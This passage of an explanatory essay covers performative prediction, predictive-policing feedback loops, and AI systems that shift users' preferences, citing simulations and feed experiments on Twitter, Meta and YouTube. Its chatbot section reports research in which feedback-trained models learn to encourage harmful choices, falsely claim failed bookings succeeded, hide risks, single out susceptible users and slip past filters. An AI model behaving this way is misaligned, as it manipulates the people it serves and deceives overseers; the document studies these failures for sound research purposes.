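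When the urn used only crimes that officers discovered, the area with the most records eventually received every patrol. Its correct share was 61.0% against the randomly chosen area and 56.7% against the area with the second most records. Giving residents' reports equal weight brought the split much closer to the correct split. For the two areas with the most records, the formula for the basic urn gives about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever police patrol, which Ensign and colleagues suspect makes the result look better than it would be.

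One fix is to discard some of the records of discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% go to area B, the police drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, their remaining records then accumulate at the same rate. The method is related to one that survey researchers use when some people are more likely than others to be in their sample. It can be wasteful, and in this example it discards 82% of the records.

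Ensign and colleagues also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial policing program, 300 times. Without the fix, the share of patrols each area received varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. With the fix, the share stayed around the correct level but was still noisy. The fix filters the records that go into the program without changing the program itself.

All of this evidence comes from a model and simulations, so it does not show what happened in any city that used the software. The fix works only if officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they notice a larger share of the crime in one area than in the other, filtering the records by patrol frequency won't remove that bias. The simulated loop did not correct itself. People had to correct it, and they needed to know how the records were produced and have a separate idea of what the patrols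 were for.

### When the world also changes for other reasons

Seasons, competitors and new laws change the data whichever model is in use. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) therefore treats the data as a mixture. A share α comes from a distribution the model does not affect, and the remaining 1 − α responds to the model. The condition for retraining to converge to a stable model becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), which is easier to meet when α is larger.

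Suppose nobody sees the fashionable café's forecast on half of the evenings, and an average of 10 people come on those evenings. Overall average attendance is then 10 + 0.6θ for a forecast of θ. The forecasts, which previously grew without limit, now settle at 25.

However, outside changes can move the stable point. If average attendance on the unaffected evenings rises from 10 to 20, overall attendance becomes 15 + 0.6θ and the stable forecast rises to 37.5. The outside change adds only 5 people to the overall average, but the loop amplifies this to 12.5. A café owner who looked only at the attendance figures could easily attribute the whole rise to the quiz's growing popularity.

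Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with using whichever model is stable at each moment. They prove that the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining therefore works well when outside change is slow but may do badly when it is fast. Even if retraining matches the stable model, it may perform poorly, because the stable model itself may be poor.

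Small samples cause a different problem, because people in a trial may not respond to a model as everyone else will. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) imagine a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers act in ways that make its forecasts come true and everyone else does the opposite, so the model looks excellent until it is released.

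Rodemann and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much worse a model can do in the wider population than in its sample. These bounds loosen as the sample changes more in response to the predictions. A job centre that uses predictions to help more of its clients will therefore find it harder to learn how well the model would do elsewhere.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded respect. They treated these changes as responses to a model that assigns job training, and calculated that the model's loss on new people could exceed its loss on the sample by up to about 0.3, with 0.29 of that coming from the 3% who changed. This gap is large, since a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of about 0.69. But it is a worst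 case, not a measured error, and the calculation did not use records of real predictions.

They advise releasing the model fitted before anyone in the sample had responded, because it has the strongest guarantee. Later rounds of testing are still useful for estimating how strongly the public will react. Perdomo and colleagues' result, which may seem to be the opposite, applies when engineers collect fresh data from the whole affected population in each round. Here, the engineers keep retraining on the same group of people.

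### Why a settled, accurate model can still be bad for people

Retraining can converge on a good outcome or a bad one. Suppose θ in the café example were instead a forecast of how many books a child will read in a year, or how many cigarettes a smoker will smoke in a day. The arithmetic would be the same. Retraining from a forecast of 0 would raise the average from 10 to 20 and leave it there, which would be good for the child and bad for the smoker.

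Moving from a stable model to the performative optimum doesn't necessarily help people either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin whose odds shift towards the forecast, and the same example works with loans. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers would default 60% and 40% of the time if forecasts had no effect. The bank charges more to borrowers it thinks are risky, so a forecast ten points above 50% adds two points to the real default rate, and a forecast ten points below subtracts two.

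The stable forecasts are default rates of 62.5% for the riskier borrowers and 37.5% for the safer ones, and both are exactly right. The optimal forecasts are more extreme, at 66.7% and 33.3%, and they shift the real rates to 63.3% and 36.7%. The average squared error falls only slightly, from 0.2344 to 0.2333, while more of the riskier borrowers default and fewer of the safer ones do.

A public forecast of a social event can influence the outcome and still be accurate. Scholars once doubted this. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that defeat it. Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, proved in 1954 that such forecasts could exist, but they did not give an efficient way to find them. Perdomo (2025) gives an efficient method in *Revisiting the Predictability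 of Performative, Social Events*.

His standard is based on *calibration*, which means that events given a 70% chance, for example, happen 70% of the time. One version of the method makes forecasts one at a time and keeps a tally of its past errors on similar cases. It chooses each forecast so that neither outcome can push the tally much further from zero. The final predictor picks at random from the rules used along the way.

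Unlike the convergence theorem, this result doesn't require people to respond smoothly to forecasts. It holds even if a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so that a tiny change in the forecast makes a large difference. But it applies only when forecasts affect outcomes without changing the recorded facts they are based on, so it doesn't cover loan applicants who change their finances to get a better score.

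Perdomo proves that a predictor that meets this standard is also performatively stable when the loss is squared error, but that it can have the highest performative risk of any predictor. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A predictor that says 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% otherwise is almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time. Its average squared error is about 0.25, and no forecast does worse. A forecast of 0% has an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time.

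A forecast of 100% also has an error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. Suppose the event is a student dropping out of school. Half the students drop out under the calibrated forecasts. Almost everyone graduates if the forecast is 0%, and almost nobody does if it is 100%. These last two forecasts are equally accurate, so the loss does not favour the school where almost everyone graduates.

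## When does it pay a system to change what its users want?

A forecast can change how many students drop out of school without changing anyone's view that graduating is better. Recommenders and chatbots can also change what people want, and when they do, the people judging the result want something somewhat different from what they wanted at the start.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If engineers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries than by encouraging healthy habits. Alice then eats badly and feels satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

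### A model in which the user's scores change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a *Markov decision process*, in which the program's actions affect the state of the world and a fixed rule sets the reward. Carroll and colleagues' version, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has a separate reward rule for each state of mind the user could be in. The program's actions can change the user's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how the user rates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.

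In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state or stays in it. Bob scores the system's actions as follows:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

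In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he wants the system to always show them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy gets the highest score from every version of the user.

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time of each action. He starts in his natural state, so the first act of influence costs 100 points and each later one earns 100:

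| Steps | Total if it never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Under the *real-time reward* objective, a system gains more reward by influencing its users over any horizon longer than two steps. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over a long period has much the same objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

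Even if the scores are right, they show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which real-time reward makes the same assumption and favours influence that neither version of the user wants. The user starts out giving 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, and after being influenced gives 25 for inaction and 20 for influence. Both versions prefer inaction by five points. Over ten steps, though, inaction earns 50 points, while influencing the user for nine steps and then stopping earns 185.

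### How old preferences can lock in

One alternative is to score everything by the user's initial preferences. Such a system leaves Bob alone if engineers measure his preferences while he is in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob then loses interest, it will show him more until he is a conspiracy theorist again, because it still scores everything by his earlier preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

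Measuring Bob's preferences again may not free him from conspiracy theories, because if the engineers ask while he still believes them, he will give the same scores as before. The measured preferences then behave like a performatively stable model, which does not change when retrained. Everitt and colleagues' method of training on predicted clicks carries a similar risk.

Scoring by initial preferences can also give a system a reason to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his initial scores count.

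### Why a shorter horizon helps only in part

A system that maximises real-time reward has no incentive to influence Bob if it plans only one or two steps ahead. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, so a system that plans over fewer steps cannot learn them.

However, a system with a short horizon can overlook the later harm from influencing its users. Clickbait gets more clicks today, but users who feel cheated then trust the site less. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

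In some cases, a system gains from influencing its users only if its planning horizon is of medium length. In one of their examples, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose videos using predictions of how long a user's whole session would last. These predictions included what the user would watch after the chosen video, so the system was less myopic than picking one video at a time makes it look. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on data from its own latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a long-horizon learner.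 Real recommenders probably meet these conditions only roughly.

### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the user does the scoring:

| Objective | Who scores the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Can reward making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Can reward winning the user over by any means |
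| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in bad preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with a ban on changing how preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for one step | Ignores later costs and limits what the system can do |
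| Privileged reward | One version chosen by the designers | Designers may choose badly |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the user could become | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward favours influencing Bob even over a single step, because Bob gives the influence 100 points once it has changed him, but gives inaction only 10 if he is left alone. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

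Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective resembles natural shifts when it uses an estimate of how preferences would normally develop. This can avoid lock-in, but it can still push the reluctant poet into poetry, because he would have kept that ambition without the assistant.

The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as inaction. If several policies qualify, it rules out any policy for which there is an alternative that some version rates higher and no version rates lower. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, whereas with Bob it may only do nothing.

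All eight objectives either reward some undesirable influence or are so cautious that the system often cannot do anything useful. The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they would. But the problem remains even though the model assumes that designers know exactly how each user's preferences would change, which no real designer does.

### A penalty for changing users

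One compromise is to keep rewarding engagement but also penalise preference changes that designers don't trust. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this in a simulation. They defined two *safe shifts*, or ways preferences might develop that designers have some reason to trust. In the first, the user's initial preferences don't change. In the second, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which the paper calls *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, the second would describe people who could see all the content and fully control how their tastes developed, but no data on such people exist.

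Carroll and colleagues measure how far a recommender has moved its users from a safe shift by calculating how engaging the items those users chose would have been under the safe preferences. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of engagement under the user's actual preferences, their initial preferences and their natural ones.

The simulated users' preferences were directions on a circle, and all the users started near the same point. They tended to move towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. At two other points on the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The results were as follows:

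| Recommender | Engagement | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gathered most users in one region of the circle. It got the most engagement, but from items those users would have slightly disliked at the start. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction but less strongly.

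The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight cost, but a company that depends on advertising might not consider it slight. The penalised system got less engagement than even the ordinary myopic one. Its higher sum is unsurprising, since it learned to maximise that sum. For the myopic recommender, the penalty happened to raise engagement.

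A real company cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from past recommendations and choices. A long-horizon recommender trained only on users simulated by this network still scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. A company relying on the network's estimates would have correctly identified the unpenalised recommender as worse, but would have put its score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

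The simulation also favours the method because the researchers assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices. They chose a set-up in which manipulating users would raise the system's reward, so the results don't show how often it would do so on real platforms.

### Polarising users before satisfying them

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) found a more elaborate strategy in a simulation of political news. A recommender showed each user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The most left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplified findings that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

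The recommender used Q-learning and trained on five users, two on the left, two on the right and one in the centre. With the left-wing users, it learned to do the following:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the posts, show mostly centrist and left-wing ones, to find out what the user likes.
2. In the second quarter, show mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicks but which push the user further left.
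3. In the second half, show mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicks more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who were not included in its training. It mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whose tastes it could not usefully change.

The recommender can get more clicks in total by giving up some early ones. If it shows the most left-wing user 30 left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. If showing eight right-wing posts first raised the user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the recommender would average 0.8 clicks from those eight posts and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing posts that followed, or 17.3 in total.

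Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would ever recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend, under the same training, if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The user changes while the rule for calculating rewards stays the same, so most methods for stopping a program from tampering with its own reward rule don't help.

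A much simpler recommender, which showed random posts for the first third of the time and then stuck to the source with the best results, earned similar rewards. Training still produced a tampering policy every time. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that a safer policy was available with little loss of reward. They may be right, but the comparison is imperfect because random posts include some from the opposing side, which also polarise users. The simulation shows that a learner can discover and exploit this kind of effect when it exists. Field experiments are needed to find out whether real users respond this way.

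### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by language models, and the researchers collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels for especially good or bad conversations. They trained the chatbot on these labels and then repeated the process with the new version. There were four settings:

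- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** The chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.
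- **Politics:** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Conversations had only one or two turns, so the chatbot did not need to plan far ahead.

In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learned to go along with harmful wishes or extreme views that users already had, which is not preference shift. The advice setting is closer to Bob's case, because the chatbot influenced what undecided users chose. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this test was less realistic, because users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience.

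At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by varying the share of susceptible users. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company checking a random sample of 100 conversations would expect only about two to involve susceptible users.

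However, the simulated users may have been unusually easy to tell apart. The researchers had another language model write background details implying that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Real conversations may contain such clues, but probably less reliably.

Two safeguards only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety training into each round improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation, because manipulation that the filter misses can still earn a thumbs-up.

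The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning may not reveal the manipulation either, since Williams and colleagues found that after training, this reasoning was heavily skewed towards justifying whatever had earned high ratings.

### Which changes are illegitimate?

People's preferences change all the time, often for the better and often with help from others, such as teachers and therapists. An AI tutor that never influenced its students would be useless. Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore define influence neutrally, as any difference from how the user's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

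They retell Bob's story with a personal trainer to show that the mathematics cannot separate good influence from bad. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives −100 points to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once energised, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone. All four scores match Bob's. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, yet any rule that uses only the scores and how they change must treat the two alike.

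The model may leave out facts that matter, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false or that exercise is good for Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that adding such facts could distinguish the cases in principle, but doubt that engineers could measure everything relevant. Some philosophers propose judging by what a person would want if they were fully informed, impartial and calm. Engineers can't ask such a person, because nobody is ever fully informed.

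Asking whether the person endorses the change doesn't settle the matter either. The unhappy poet wanted his new life beforehand. Bob would have refused his conversion to conspiracy theories beforehand but approves of it afterwards, and Diana would respond to the nudge in the same way.

In some cases, how a change comes about is a better guide. The booking chatbot lied, and the advice chatbot hid risks. Users who found out would have good reason to object, even if they were happy with what they ended up doing. A tutor who changes a student's mind with evidence can explain the method without making it less effective. But this test does not settle Diana's case, since a nudge can be open and still unwelcome.

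The reward rules in the model score the system's actions, not the change from one state of mind to another, so they cannot directly represent an objection to how a change came about. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting users score such changes too. Bob would presumably give his conversion a low score before it happened and a high score afterwards, so the designers would still have to decide which score to use.

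## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

Bob, the reluctant poet and the simulated news readers changed because researchers wrote rules that made them change. Real users may respond differently, and several large experiments have tested this, mostly with political content. The results are easy to misread because a feed can change what people see, click, believe and want, and people often mistake evidence of one change for evidence of another.

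Suppose a news site moves an inflammatory story from the bottom of the page to the top. More readers see it and click on it, but they might have clicked just as often a year ago if it had been at the top then. To show that their tastes have changed, a researcher would have to offer them the same page before and after a period of exposure and find that they choose differently. Even then, they might have changed their beliefs rather than their wants, as when a reader switches to an outlet they have come to think is more accurate.

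Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe how these changes could feed each other. Users engage more with some kinds of content, the recommender shows them more of it, and this changes what they think, which in turn changes what they engage with. Their review found evidence for each link in at least some settings. But the effects were often small, and the studies measured such different things that their results could not be combined to show a complete loop.

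### What feeds show and what users say they want

An *engagement-based* feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or linger on them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological list of recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Over about two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each feed for 806 US users. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

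The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much a quantity varies. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations takes someone from the middle to about the 58th percentile. Compared with the chronological feed, tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents (0.17).

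Users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but rated the political tweets it chose lower (by 0.18). In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor measure of what these users said they wanted from political tweets.

Milli and colleagues asked users what they wanted only once, so their audit can show a mismatch between what users wanted and what they were shown, but not whether those wants had changed. If anything, the mismatch is weak evidence against the worst case, in which a recommender completely remakes its users' tastes, because those users would presumably be content with what it showed them.

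Ranking by stated preferences also had a drawback. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the roughly twenty tweets shown to each user by that user's stated preferences, the top ten contained less hostility than the algorithm's choices. But this was mainly because users had rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar mismatch on X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They compared the values that 715 US users said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. Users' own values had an average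 correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm tended to promote. The second figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication again found a negative figure for Democrats, but a slightly positive one for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with a post may therefore see more posts to argue with, and replying to those may lead the algorithm to show even more.

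If this loop exists, it is a self-reinforcing proxy optimum without any preference shift, because the system would collect more and more replies from someone who never wanted the posts. Epstein and colleagues have not tested the loop causally, and their evidence on replies is thin. They analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

### Turning off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram

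Only an experiment can show how a feed affects people, because an audit just describes the feed. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on a set of experiments published in 2023. In the best-known one, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and surveyed them between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

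According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Other studies of Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes, even though like-minded content was common and sharing amplified political news.

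The Meta experiments changed what people saw and how much they engaged, but had no detectable effect on what they thought. This could mean that the algorithm had never influenced these users' politics, or that it had influenced them years earlier and the influence persisted after the researchers turned the algorithm off.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 US participants. In the first three, participants watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched and two on the other side, while others got three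 on the same side and one on the other. Sessions averaged about 23 minutes.

The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives, who started with a conservative video, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced lists. Liberals, who started with a liberal video, chose liberal videos 6 points more often.

These changes could have happened without any change in taste. Someone who picked at random from the slanted lists would choose a video on the opening video's side 75% of the time at the first choice. Because the slant follows whatever they watched last, this would fall to 62.5% at the second choice and keep falling towards 50%. The average over four choices would be about 62%, 12 points more than with balanced lists. The conservatives' choices moved by about that much, and the liberals' choices moved by less.

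Opinions hardly moved. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect algorithmic effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted lists moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In a fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage. Their opinions did not detectably differ between sequences that became more extreme and sequences that stayed at the same level.

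Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that large, immediate effects on most viewers are unlikely, at least for these two issues. They stress that 23 minutes of viewing cannot rule out effects that build up over months, or strong effects on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations in their study also did not adapt to each viewer's history, as a personalised feed would.

### Switching the algorithm on

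In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published an experiment that reordered posts on X during the 2024 US election campaign. They used a browser extension, which did not require the company's cooperation, to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the ranked feed. This changed *affective polarization*, which is how much more people dislike the other party than their own.

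That contrasts with the Meta results, possibly because the extension targeted only hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the experiment ran during the most heated phase of the campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, and measured only short-term effects. The experiment showed that a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, but it did not show that a feed changes what people want.

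Gauthier and colleagues tested whether starting to use an algorithm has a different effect from stopping. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers surveyed US users, then paid them to use one or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. This created four groups:

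| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities matching Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

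In every row, switching the algorithm on moved people towards the conservative side, and switching it off made no significant difference. Switching it on shifted an index combining all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch detectably affected which party people identified with or their affective polarization. The effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly moved.

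A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not prove that the two effects differ. But if switching the algorithm off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on, it should have moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 in the conservative direction. A rough calculation from the published estimates, treating the two groups as independent, puts the gap at nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

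Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to changes users had made to their own surroundings. The algorithm showed them more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Only 599 participants provided data on their feeds at that stage, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

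Switching off a feed's algorithm may not fully undo any harm it caused, because the user keeps the list of followed accounts that the algorithm helped to build. Their chronological feed therefore differs from the one they would have had if they had never used the algorithm.

The experiment does not prove that the effect is irreversible, though, because no users switched the algorithm on and then off again. Most users had kept X's default feed, but those who turned the algorithm on had earlier chosen the chronological feed. They may have been more easily influenced by the algorithm for reasons the survey missed. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for differences such as age and education, but they accept that personality could contribute.

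It is also unclear whether anyone's wants changed. The shift in policy priorities is the best evidence that they did, since a person who ranks immigration higher wants the government to do something different. But seven weeks is a short time for such a change, and answers about priorities can depend on recent news. Following new accounts is weaker evidence, because a person could start following an activist whose posts they would always have enjoyed but had never come across.

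### How far can a platform steer people?

In 2022, Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure called *performative power*, which puts results like these on a common footing. It is the largest average change that a platform could cause in its users by changing its algorithm:

*P* = max over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*ᶠ(*u*))]

Here *f* is a change the platform could make, *z*(*u*) is the current data on user *u*, and *z*ᶠ(*u*) is what that data would be after the change. The researcher chooses which data to consider and how to measure the distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*ᶠ(*u*).

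The choice of distance matters a great deal, because a platform can have considerable power over what people watch and very little over what they think. If the distance is the change in the liberal share of the videos a person chooses, the platform's performative power over the conservatives in Liu and colleagues' study was at least 0.12, ignoring sampling error, since switching from balanced to slanted lists moved that share by 12 points. If the distance is the change in their policy opinions instead, the largest effect found among conservatives gives a lower bound of only 0.03.

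Average effects give only a lower bound on performative power, because the platform might be able to make a different change with a larger effect, and because movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Performative power counts the distance each person moves. If a feed pushed half its users ten points to the left and half ten points to the right, the average effect would be zero, but the feed's performative power would be ten points.

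Hardt and colleagues also relate performative power to what a company gains from influencing its users. A platform with little of this power can hardly do better than predict people as they are, while one with a lot may profit from steering them, as the café did by posting a forecast of 22.

Mendler-Dünner, Hardt and Gabriele Carovano later applied the idea to online search. Their browser extension randomly rearranged search results in the background, as a change to the search engine's algorithm might, and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. They used this data to estimate how much web traffic a search engine could redirect by reordering its results, which is useful evidence in competition cases. But someone who clicks on a result because it is at the top may want exactly what they wanted before. Measuring power over what people want would require a way to measure how far their wants had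 moved, and wants are much harder to record than clicks.

### What individual experiments leave out

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of either a few thousand people at most, on a research team's own platform, or a small share of users on a large platform. The rest of the system stayed much the same. Writers kept writing for the existing algorithm, participants' friends kept their usual feeds, and the company kept training its model on everyone's data. The experiments therefore missed any effect that works through these other parts.

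Suppose 20% of posts on a platform are angry before the company introduces ranking. The algorithm favours angry posts, so writers gradually learn to produce more of them, until they make up 40% of all posts and 50% of those in the ranked feed. A researcher then moves a thousand people to a chronological feed, where 40% of the posts they see are angry, and reports an effect of 10 percentage points. Without ranking, the figure would still be 20%, so the full effect is 30 points. The experiment misses two-thirds of it because the chronological feed also contains the extra angry posts that writers produce because of ranking.

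The figures are invented, but Milli and colleagues raise the same problem with their own audit and the Meta experiment. Their chronological baseline contains whatever writers have learned to post, from accounts that users may have found through the algorithm. Liu and colleagues also note that they held the supply of videos largely fixed.

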